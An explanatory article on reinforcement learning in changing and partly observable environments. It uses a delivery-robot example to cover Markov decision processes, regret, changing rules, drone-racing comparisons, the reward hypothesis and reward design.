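# Reinforcement learning for agents in changing and partly unknown environments

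## Agents, rewards and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. Everything that responds to the agent is its environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to maximize its total reward over time. The agent is not told which action was right, whereas in supervised learning each training example comes with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name two distinguishing features: the agent searches by trial and error, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

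The idea of trial-and-error learning comes from animal psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that animals become more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if it led to satisfaction, and less likely if it led to discomfort. Optimal control developed separately, as the study of how best to steer a system whose behaviour the engineer already knows. In the 1950s Richard Bellman introduced that field's central equation and the Markov decision process, a model that reinforcement learning still uses. In 1968 Michie and Chambers described BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. Earlier work on this task had relied on a teacher who could already balance the pole, but BOXES received only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. Sutton and Barto count it among the best early examples of learning under incomplete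 knowledge. They say trial and error and optimal control joined fully only in 1989, when Chris Watkins treated learning from experience as a way of solving Markov decision processes.

People often recommend reinforcement learning for "non-static" environments because the agent needs no description of its world in advance. Whether this advice is sound depends on what is changing.

### The Markov decision process

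One example of an agent is a robot that delivers parcels around a town. It stands at a kerb, across the road from the customer's door. Its state is the information it acts on, here its position and the colour of the pedestrian light. Its three actions are to cross, to wait ten seconds, and to go round by the footbridge. The robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and −50 for a collision, and either event ends the trip. Everything else gives a reward of 0. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state, such as "cross on green, wait on red".

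Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's environment therefore includes its own motors and battery, along with pedestrians, drivers and other robots.

A Markov decision process describes this mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$. This probability depends on nothing earlier than $s$ and $a$, which is called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto advise reading the property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The model also assumes that the probabilities and rewards themselves stay the same over time. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers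 and colleagues (2017) call this the key assumption in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

The agent usually has to learn without knowing these probabilities. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes the standard set-up, in which the agent starts with a list of possible states and actions but does not know what the actions do or what rewards they bring.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of its future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

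$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery on the sixth step is worth $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9. A discount factor of 0.9 can represent either a preference for early rewards or a one-in-ten chance that the task ends at each step. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

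An action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the light changes colour with probability 0.2 in each ten-second step. Crossing on green always succeeds, so its value is 10. One crossing in five on red ends in a collision, so the value of crossing on red is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$. Taking the footbridge delivers the parcel on the sixth step, so its value is 5.9 whatever the colour of the light. Waiting on red earns no immediate reward, but the light turns green with probability 0.2 and stays red with probability 0.8. The value of waiting, $w$, therefore satisfies $w = 0.9\,(0.2 \times 10 + 0.8\,w)$, which gives about 6.4. Bellman's equation is the general form of this step and relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can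 follow it.

| State | Cross | Wait | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light green | 10 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Light red | −2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

The best policy chooses the action with the largest number in each row, so the robot crosses on green and waits on red. Beyond these six numbers, the robot needs no other information about the crossing to follow this policy, and methods such as Q-learning estimate them directly from experience.

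Regret is the total reward the best fixed policy would be expected to earn over a given number of steps, minus the total the agent actually collected (Padakandla, 2020, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*). If the light is green on half of the robot's arrivals, the best policy earns an average return of 8.2 per trip. A robot that always takes the footbridge earns 5.9, so its regret after a hundred trips is about 230. A learning agent cannot avoid regret altogether, because it has to try actions that turn out badly, but it can slow the growth. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report that in the simplest case, a choice among slot machines with fixed odds, the UCB1 algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

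### Four things that "non-static" can mean

The light at the crossing changes all day, but the robot didn't have to relearn anything in the calculation above. So "the environment changes" is a poor description of a problem. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, object to the term "non-stationarity" for similar reasons. For any change, they ask which component changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how well the agent can observe it. The answers distinguish four situations at the crossing.

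**Visible change under fixed rules.** When a robot at a crossing sees the light turn red, the same policy that had it cross on green has it wait. One fixed policy is enough, however often or unpredictably the light changes. Many apparent changes in an environment's rules also fall into this category if the designer chooses the state well. Padakandla gives the example of an agent that sets the green times at a road junction, where the inflow of cars varies with the time of day and with special events. If the state holds only the number of cars in each lane, the probabilities of what happens next seem to shift between morning and noon. Adding the time and a calendar of events to the state makes much of that shift predictable.

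**A hidden cause.** Suppose a van parks in front of the light, so the robot at the kerb cannot see its colour. The rules of the crossing have not changed. The light is red half the time, so crossing blind gives an average return of only 4. A robot with no memory therefore takes the footbridge on every trip, for a return of 5.9. Now suppose the robot saw the light ten seconds earlier, on the way to the kerb. If the light was green then, it is still green with probability 0.8, and crossing gives an average return of 7.6. If it was red, the footbridge is still the better choice. Remembering the earlier colour raises the robot's average return to about 6.8.

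A problem of this sort is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the general remedy that Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation, and uses it as the input to its policy. At the crossing, the robot only needs to store the last colour it saw and the time since then. Given both, the odds of a safe crossing are fixed again, and the robot is back in an ordinary Markov decision process. A radio signal from the light would work even better, because it would put the current colour into the state and restore the original table, with its average of 8.2. The town stays the same in all these cases, and only the contents of the state differ. Faulty perception can have the same effect as the van. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) includes the case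 of an agent that meets apparent change because it perceives the state badly, while the underlying physics stays the same.

**Changing rules.** The council then lets lorries turn across the road while the pedestrian light is green, and 15 per cent of crossings on green now end in a collision. The same action in the same state now has different consequences. The value of crossing on green has dropped from 10 to 1, and the best policy is to always use the footbridge. Padakandla models such an environment as a series of Markov decision processes that share states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. The environment switches from one process to the next at moments called changepoints. Rules can also drift, as when a road surface slowly wears smooth.

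Ordinary regret is a weak measure here because it compares the agent with the best fixed policy. Over a hundred trips before the change and a hundred after it, that policy is to take the footbridge every time. A robot that did so would have zero regret, even though it gave up 2.3 per trip for the first hundred trips. Dynamic regret includes that loss because it compares the agent with the best policy at each moment.

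Formally, the designer can treat the council's decision as one more hidden part of the state. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents changing rules and hidden state as complementary views of one problem. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that an environment that switches among a few hidden modes, each with fixed rules, has an exact equivalent among POMDPs. How much this helps depends on the robot's experience. If it has met both versions of the crossing before, a near miss with a lorry may be enough to identify the current one, but if it has never met turning lorries, it has to learn the new rules from scratch. Learning is impossible in an environment that changes arbitrarily, because the past carries no consistent information about the future. Every method for handling changing rules therefore assumes some structure in the change, for instance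 that it is slow or that it comes in occasional jumps.

**Other agents that learn.** Suppose the traffic is ordinary drivers instead of lorries. If a crossing on green ends in a collision with probability $f$, crossing is worth $10 - 60f$, which is better than taking the footbridge as long as $f$ is below about 7 per cent. If the drivers have settled habits, even erratic ones, $f$ is constant in the town, and the robot can learn it as it learns the timing of the light. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make the same point more generally, that single-agent methods suffice when the other agents do not learn.

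But if the robot brakes for every approaching car, drivers may learn that they need not yield to it, and $f$ rises until the robot is better off taking the footbridge. If the robot becomes bolder, the drivers may become careful again. They are reacting to the robot's policy, whereas the council would have admitted the lorries whatever the robot did. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) distinguishes passive change, which past actions do not influence, from active change, which they do. Active change can also occur without other learners, as when the robot wears out its own wheels, but learners are especially difficult to deal with because they have their own aims.

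In principle, a hidden state can still account for the other drivers' learning. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a learner as a function from past observations to a present policy, so if those functions are fixed, a state that contained every driver's full history would again obey fixed rules. However, no robot could observe or store such a state. The simpler model with a few hidden modes does not fit either, because it assumes that modes are few and seldom change. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* points out that every combination of the other agents' policies would count as a mode, and that agents that learn may change their policies all the time. Researchers therefore usually use a different model, the stochastic game, in which the joint actions of all the agents determine the rewards and the next state.

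### What the convergence proofs assume

A convergence proof shows that an algorithm's estimates settle on the true values, given enough experience. Padakandla lists two assumptions behind the classical proofs: rewards are bounded, and the transition probabilities and reward function do not change over time. Q-learning also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The visible traffic light can meet these conditions, and so can the light behind the van, but only once the robot's memory supplies a proper state. Turning lorries and adapting drivers violate the second assumption, so the proofs do not apply to them.

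This matters in practice because the proofs' requirements can work against an agent whose world changes. They typically require a shrinking step size, the fraction by which each new experience moves an estimate, so that chance fluctuations average out. Suppose the robot estimates the value of crossing on green as the plain average over all its crossings, and has made 1,000 safe ones when the lorries arrive and the true value drops overnight to 1. The average falls slowly from 10, and in expectation it takes about 835 more crossings, about 125 of them collisions, to drop below the footbridge's value of 5.9.

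An agent may still do well without a guarantee. Sutton and Barto describe a simple learner for tic-tac-toe that converges to the best play against any fixed opponent if its step size shrinks properly. If the step size stays above zero, the learner also plays well against opponents who change slowly. With a constant step size of one tenth, a single collision would lower the robot's estimate from 10 to 4 and make it switch to the footbridge, but a freak accident in an unchanged town would also have this effect. Drivers who respond to the robot are harder to handle than slow drift, because each correction the robot makes can alter the behaviour it is trying to track.

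## Deciding whether reward learning suits the problem

People who recommend reinforcement learning for a changing world usually rely on three claims: the environment is too complex for anyone to specify good behaviour in advance, fixed behaviour becomes wrong when the environment changes, and a designer can score outcomes without knowing which actions were correct. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) makes all three claims in its introduction. It describes reward as feedback that tells the agent less than a list of correct actions would, but more than data without feedback.

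If all these claims are true of a problem, an agent that learns from scores is an obvious candidate. But each is true of fewer problems than it seems, and other methods can sometimes meet the same need.

### Do the claims hold?

A designer who cannot write down good behaviour may still be able to calculate it. The best policy for the delivery robot at its crossing took only a few lines of arithmetic, because the example gave the collision odds and the timing of the light. Nobody could list the motor commands that take a racing drone round a track in the shortest time, but engineers know the equations of motion well enough for a computer to find a very fast trajectory in a few hours. People can also demonstrate skills, such as driving, that they cannot write as rules. Hard-to-specify behaviour is therefore a reason to use reward learning only if the designer also lacks a usable model and usable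 demonstrations.

The claim about fixed behaviour is true of a fixed sequence of actions, but often false of a fixed policy. The robot's policy for the traffic light became wrong only when the lorries arrived. Even then, the robot has to adapt, but it doesn't need reward learning to do so. It could count collisions, re-estimate the danger and recalculate its policy.

Scoring is easiest when success is a physical event that instruments can record, such as crossing a finish line. It also has to be possible wherever the agent learns. A simulator tracks every vehicle, so it can count near misses exactly. A robot learning on a real street can count only the near misses its own sensors pick up, so it learns from an incomplete count.

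### Learning once or learning throughout deployment

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues object more generally that most learning algorithms are poorly suited to nonstationary environments. If so, it seems backwards to recommend reinforcement learning because the world changes. Their survey mainly covers change that other agents cause and excludes environments that change for other reasons, but the classical convergence proofs fail in both cases.

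How much this matters depends on when the agent learns. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes that designers today typically train an agent, stop its learning, and then deploy it as a fixed policy. During training, the problem can have fixed rules even if conditions vary. In a technique called domain randomization, for example, a simulator might draw a new collision rate for every trip, always from the same range. The draw is then a hidden cause with fixed odds, like the light behind the parked van. The objection does not apply to such training, and the main risk becomes that the real world will fall outside the range the designer chose.

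The objection applies fully to an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Some of its experience was gathered under rules that no longer apply, and it makes its mistakes in the real world. In the earlier example, the robot that averaged all its past crossings had about 125 collisions before it switched to the footbridge. In a simulator, those collisions would have used only computing time.

The claim that reinforcement learning suits changing environments can mean that it produces fixed policies that work in a wide range of conditions, or that it can revise a policy once conditions leave that range. A designer needs separate evidence for each of these abilities.

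### What the alternatives need

**Planning** needs a model, a description of what each action leads to. A common version in robotics is model predictive control. Many times a second, the controller uses the model to find the best sequence of actions for a short period ahead. It carries out only the first action, observes the result, and calculates again. Replanning corrects small errors, but if the model is badly wrong, every new plan is based on the same mistake.

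**Adaptive control** requires knowing the form of the model but not all its constants. The controller estimates the missing constants from recent measurements and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. At the crossing, the designer may know that crossing on green is worth $10 - 60f$ without knowing the collision rate $f$. A robot that estimates $f$ from its last few hundred crossings can switch to the footbridge once the estimate exceeds about 7 per cent. It can adapt quickly because it has only one number to learn, but it will miss any danger that the formula leaves out, such as ice on the footbridge.

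**Imitation** needs demonstrations from someone who already does the task well, in conditions like those the agent will face. It requires no reward and no dangerous trial and error, but demonstrations go out of date. A robot that learned to cross a road by copying pedestrians will go on crossing after lorries start using it.

**A robust fixed policy** needs limits on what can change, and it gives up some performance in ordinary conditions. Suppose the robot works in two equally common kinds of town and cannot tell which kind it is in. Crossing on green is always safe in the first kind, but in the second, 15 per cent of crossings on green end in a collision. Crossing on green is then worth 5.5 on average, less than the footbridge's 5.9, so the best fixed policy without memory always takes the footbridge. In the safe towns, this policy scores 4.1 less than crossing would on every trip where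 the robot arrives at a green light.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes be combined with these methods. It is one way to compute a robust fixed policy, for example, and a planner can use a model that an agent has learned. The table lists suggested starting points.

| What is unknown | Speed of change | Cost of a mistake | Simulator | Scoring | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little that matters | Any, if visible | Any | Not essential | Possible | Planning with the known model |
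| A few constants in a known model | Slow enough to measure | Moderate | Useful for testing | Possible | Adaptive control |
| The rules that experts follow | Slow | High | None | Difficult | Imitation |
| The best behaviour, within a known range of conditions | Any, within the range | High | Good | Possible in the simulator | Reward learning in the simulator, then a fixed policy |
| What actions lead to | Slower than the agent learns | Low | None | Possible during deployment | Reward learning throughout deployment |
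| What actions lead to | Faster than the agent learns | High | None | Any | Human control, or a cautious fixed rule |

### Drone racing as a test

Drone racing is a good test of these methods because results are timed and small errors cause crashes. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning with two forms of optimal control on a track designed by a professional pilot. The first, trajectory tracking, followed a flight plan that specified where the drone should be at each moment and took hours to compute in advance. The second, contouring control, followed a path but set the timing during the flight.

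The reinforcement learning policy had no path to follow. At each step $k$ of its training it received the reward

$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k \rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert$$

Here $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate, and the last penalises spinning. The reward was −10 for a collision and +10 for finishing the race.

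All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The controllers planned with it, and the policy trained in a simulator built on it, with some random variation in thrust and drag. Song and colleagues tested each method in that simulator, in a more realistic one, and on a real drone. The simulator tests used 50 random starting positions. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

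| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The two controllers, trajectory tracking and contouring control, were slightly faster when their model was exactly right but much less reliable when it was wrong. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available power, leaving none for corrections. Earlier teams had made both controllers work on real drones by slowing them down. At the reduced speeds, trajectory tracking completed every run with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, and contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds.

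Song and colleagues then investigated why reinforcement learning did better. When they gave it the same trajectory-tracking objective as model predictive control, it followed the trajectory less accurately, and both methods failed in the realistic simulator, so better optimization did not explain its advantage. Next they used reinforcement learning without randomization to train one policy to track the trajectory and another to make progress towards the gates. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed and the progress policy passed every gate. They conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it could optimize the task itself. A drone that falls behind its planned trajectory has to aim for a position it may be unable to reach, whereas one trained to make progress can head for the next gate from wherever it is.

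This is strong evidence for using reward learning to produce a robust fixed policy. The policy kept control even on a run where an old battery caused a large drop in voltage. Because the policy did not change in flight, the study provides no evidence about learning during deployment. It also did not test adaptive control, since both controllers planned with the same simple model throughout.

In June 2022 the policy also beat three professional human pilots, but it had the advantages of faster reactions and almost exact position data from a motion-capture system. The position data may matter a good deal. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an instrumented arena, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without instruments.

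A team from Delft University of Technology used no external tracking. In April 2025 its drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone estimated its position from a single camera and motion sensors. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in a randomized simulator, sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The fastest two-lap run took 16.56 seconds, and the top speed was just over 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that an entry with separate planning and control modules reached 43.2 km/h in the championship's time trial. But the teams' systems differed in many other ways, so the speed gap is weak evidence about the training method.

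The Delft results also show a trade-off between robustness and speed. The team's most reliable policy succeeded on 88.4 per cent of its 43 flights, but took about 23 seconds to complete the course. The policies that took 16 or 17 seconds were riskier.

One part of the system did adapt between flights, without using reward. Crashes and repairs kept shifting the camera on its flexible mount, so the team would fly a cautious policy round the track and a program would adjust its estimate of the camera's angle until the gates it expected to see lined up with the recorded images. In a test on one real flight, 40 rounds of adjustment raised the average overlap between expected and recorded gates from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimation, as in adaptive control, suits this sort of problem because the designers knew the shape of the gates and lacked only a few constants.

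In a separate race with four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone and came third. It could not detect other drones, so more training on the same task would not have helped.

In the following season's final, in January 2026, the pilot Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's autonomous drone by five heats to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reported that TII Racing had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds. But Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that the drone was sensitive to unfamiliar lighting and to disturbance from nearby drones, and that it could not recover from a crash as Kim could. She added that the team had trained its models with disturbances, but that in real racing "you only discover the problems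 after the flight".

### Is the world too large to learn once?

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton expect such surprises to be normal. Their 2024 "big world hypothesis", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues explain in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) that an agent this small may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, so it does better to keep adjusting an approximate one. This would be a reason to keep learning even if the world's rules never changed. For example, a robot that can remember only 20 of a town's 2,000 streets should keep relearning the streets on its current round.

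Lewandowski and colleagues also construct a mathematical setting in which this is always true. The environment is a computation that runs the agent as a small part of itself, so the agent is always smaller than its world. In this setting, any agent that stops learning performs below its potential. But the result depends heavily on how they measure performance. In their experiments, they measure how much continued learning improves an agent's predictions compared with a version that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops scores badly almost by definition. The work makes the hypothesis precise, but whether a particular delivery route or racetrack is a "big world" remains an empirical question. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, also struggled to keep adapting in their experiments.

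Sutton and David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. They contrast this with today's language models, which are trained on huge amounts of human data and then fine-tuned on expert examples and human preferences. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed say that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake".

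Both men now run companies that pursue these ideas. Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026 to build an agent that keeps learning in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is committed to reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in its first major funding round (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but not that the idea is right.

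The leading laboratories generally start with human data and then apply reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the answer. The model they release has weights that stay fixed while people use it. A good argument for this order is that reward learning needs some successes to reinforce. An agent that begins with random actions may never solve a hard problem, but a model that has learned from human text will sometimes produce a good attempt. Silver and Sutton themselves credit the human-data approach with "a sweeping level of generality", and it has produced the most capable general-purpose systems so far.

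Developers have reason to fix a model's weights before release, because a model that goes on learning may stop behaving like the version they tested. A model with fixed weights can still adapt to some extent by responding to recent experience that it receives as input.

Some researchers also hope that broad enough training will make later learning unnecessary. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* connects this hope with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained across a wide range of simulated worlds should work in the real one with no further learning. The paper also argues that learned simulators will always be approximate, so agents will have to cope with some mismatch between simulation and reality.

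The dispute is about both where an agent's knowledge should come from and whether it should ever stop learning, and these questions can be answered independently. The Delft team's control network learned entirely from simulated experience and had stopped learning by the time it raced. A language model could start from human text and keep learning from its users.

A middle course is to continue training but have people decide when to update the deployed agent. During the competition, the Delft team trained several policies and developed its fastest one from an earlier version. The team could test each version before updating the drone. This works when the world changes more slowly than the team can produce and test updates. A delivery company could retrain its robots within days of the lorries' arrival and keep them on the footbridge in the meantime. But if drivers adjust to each new version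 within hours, the company's test results will be out of date almost as soon as the robots return to the street.

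## Choosing a reward and foreseeing the behaviour it produces

A designer who chooses reward learning has to express the goal in numbers. With rewards of 10 for a delivery and −50 for a collision, the delivery robot will take a collision risk of almost 7 per cent to avoid the footbridge. A delivery company would probably reject that risk if asked directly.

Some goals have no reward that expresses them exactly. More often, a suitable reward exists, but the designer writes a different one and discovers the mistake from the agent's behaviour.

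### Can a reward express any goal?

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. If it is true, a designer can specify any goal by choosing the right reward.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. Because actions have uncertain results, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. They prove that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from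 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

**Completeness** requires that, for any two outcomes, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The company must therefore compare a parcel that arrives an hour late with a pedestrian who gets a fright, though it may judge them equally bad. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a real restriction because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable.

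Transitivity means that if the company prefers crossing to taking the footbridge, and taking the footbridge to leaving the parcel at the depot, it must also prefer crossing to leaving the parcel at the depot.

**Independence** means that if the company prefers A to B, it must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. A limit on average accidents can break this rule. Suppose the company wants the fastest deliveries that cause at most one collision per 1,000 planned trips. The crossing causes two, so the company prefers the footbridge. If the depot then cancels half of all trips at random, the crossing causes only one, and the company prefers it because it is faster. The cancellations are the same under both plans, yet they reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that goals with constraints can fall outside the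 hypothesis.

**Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the robot, a safe crossing is best, the footbridge comes next and a collision is worst. The company must therefore be indifferent between crossing and taking the footbridge at some level of collision risk. Under the rewards above, that level is 7 per cent. A company that wouldn't accept any collision risk, however small, to gain speed breaks this axiom.

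**Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. If a delivery is worth 10 more than a failed trip, and a ten-second wait has a discount of 0.9, then a delivery after the wait is worth 9 more than a failure after the wait. The same factor must apply to every other pair of outcomes that could follow the wait. The value $u$ of a history then has the familiar form

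$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows it, and $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. The discount $\gamma(t)$ can vary from step to step, and a constant discount factor is a special case.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone are enough to give every whole history a value. A designer could always define the reward for a step as the change in that value, but the reward might then depend on the entire history so far. Temporal γ-indifference allows the reward to depend only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward.

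The theorem doesn't show how many human goals satisfy the axioms, but designers can use the axioms as a list of questions to ask about a goal. A company with a fixed accident limit, for example, would learn that it may need a method that handles constraints separately.

### A goal that no Markov reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple goal that no Markov reward function can express: act differently in two states. For example, a robot might travel back and forth between two junctions, where turning left or right always leads to the other junction. The town wants it to turn in different directions at the two junctions, to spread the wear on the pavements. The acceptable policies are left-right (left at the first junction, right at the second) and right-left.

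No reward on states and actions makes both left-right and right-left optimal without also making the unacceptable policies, left-left and right-right, optimal. If left-right is optimal, left must be a best action at the first junction and right a best action at the second. If right-left is also optimal, right must be a best action at the first junction and left at the second. Both actions are then best at both junctions, so left-left and right-right are optimal too. This happens because the reward scores each turn separately, while the goal depends on how the two turns relate.

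Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference. At the second junction, right is better if the agent turned left at the first, and left is better if it turned right. But under the axiom, an earlier step can only multiply a preference by a factor of zero or more, so it can never reverse the preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call the underlying idea "memorylessness", meaning that someone comparing two possible futures should be able to ignore the past.

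Adding the previous turn to the state solves this problem, because the designer can then reward a turn that differs from it. The same remedy helped the robot behind the parked van, where the state also lacked something from the past. The example shows a limit on rewards for a given definition of the state. A designer who notices the problem can usually get round it by enlarging the state, but the agent then has more states to learn about.

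Abel and colleagues also tested how common such goals are. They generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and picked random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all of their settings, for some of these sets, no reward made exactly those policies optimal. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to the goals people have, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. More usefully, they also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a full description of the environment, which designers who use reinforcement learning often lack.

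### Several aims and one number

Most real goals combine several aims, such as speed, safety and low energy use. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a single number can represent several aims as a weighted combination, and that maximising reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. It also argues for a general method over separate methods for special cases, since a solution to the general problem covers them too.

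Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagree, and recommend giving the agent a separate reward for each aim. One of their objections is that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. To illustrate, suppose the company scores three routes for speed and for quietness:

| Route | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 |
| Back lanes | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |

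The company wants every trip to be tolerably fast and tolerably quiet, so it prefers the mixed route. But if speed has weight $w$ and quietness has weight $1 - w$, the fast route's total is $10w$, the quiet route's is $10(1-w)$ and the mixed route's is 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the mixed route.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Silver and colleagues say that a reward can represent other attitudes, such as aversion to risk. The company could reward the robot at the end of each trip with the lower of its two scores, which gives 4 for the mixed route and 0 for the others. The state would have to include both scores during the trip.

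Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent strict priorities, such as "safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker". Such priorities violate continuity, but a large penalty can approximate them. With a penalty of 10,000 per collision, the robot would refuse a one-in-1,000 risk of collision but still accept one in a million. Whether that is close enough depends on the company.

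Their most relevant objection for a changing world is that an agent that sees only a total reward adapts slowly when its goals change. It cannot tell how much of the total came from speed and how much from quietness, so if the town bans noise at night, it has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that learned about each aim separately can recombine what it knows almost at once. Silver and colleagues wrote their paper before this criticism appeared and don't answer it. The objection is a good reason to record the parts of a reward separately even when training uses only their sum.

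*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies when Markov rewards can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal goals. A modal goal concerns what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its depot.

### How a helpful bonus changes behaviour

A goal may be hard to learn even when the reward expresses it perfectly. Abel, Dabney and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to define the task and using it to provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task.

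A sparse reward is almost always zero. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, received 0 throughout each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A reward like this is easy to get right because it depends only on the result. But an agent that begins with random actions may almost never reach a distant goal, and until it does, the reward gives it no way to tell which actions are better. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, like the racing drone's reward for progress towards the next gate. Designers therefore often add bonuses to a sparse reward, but these can change which behaviour is best.

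Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal, which it can do on the eighth step. To encourage it to explore, the designer adds a checkpoint that pays 1 at every visit. The checkpoint is not on the way to the goal. The robot can reach it on the first step and return to it on every second step after that. Circling forever is then worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

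while going to the goal is worth $10\gamma^7$.

| Discount factor | Circling | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.78 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 6.98 |

The best policy is to circle and never reach the goal. Longer training would only make the robot circle more reliably. Raising the discount factor doesn't help either, because it increases the value of an endless stream of small rewards more than the value of a single large one. No discount factor makes the goal the better choice here. Raising the goal's reward would work, but the amount needed depends on the discount factor. It is just over 11 at 0.9 and about 54 at 0.99.

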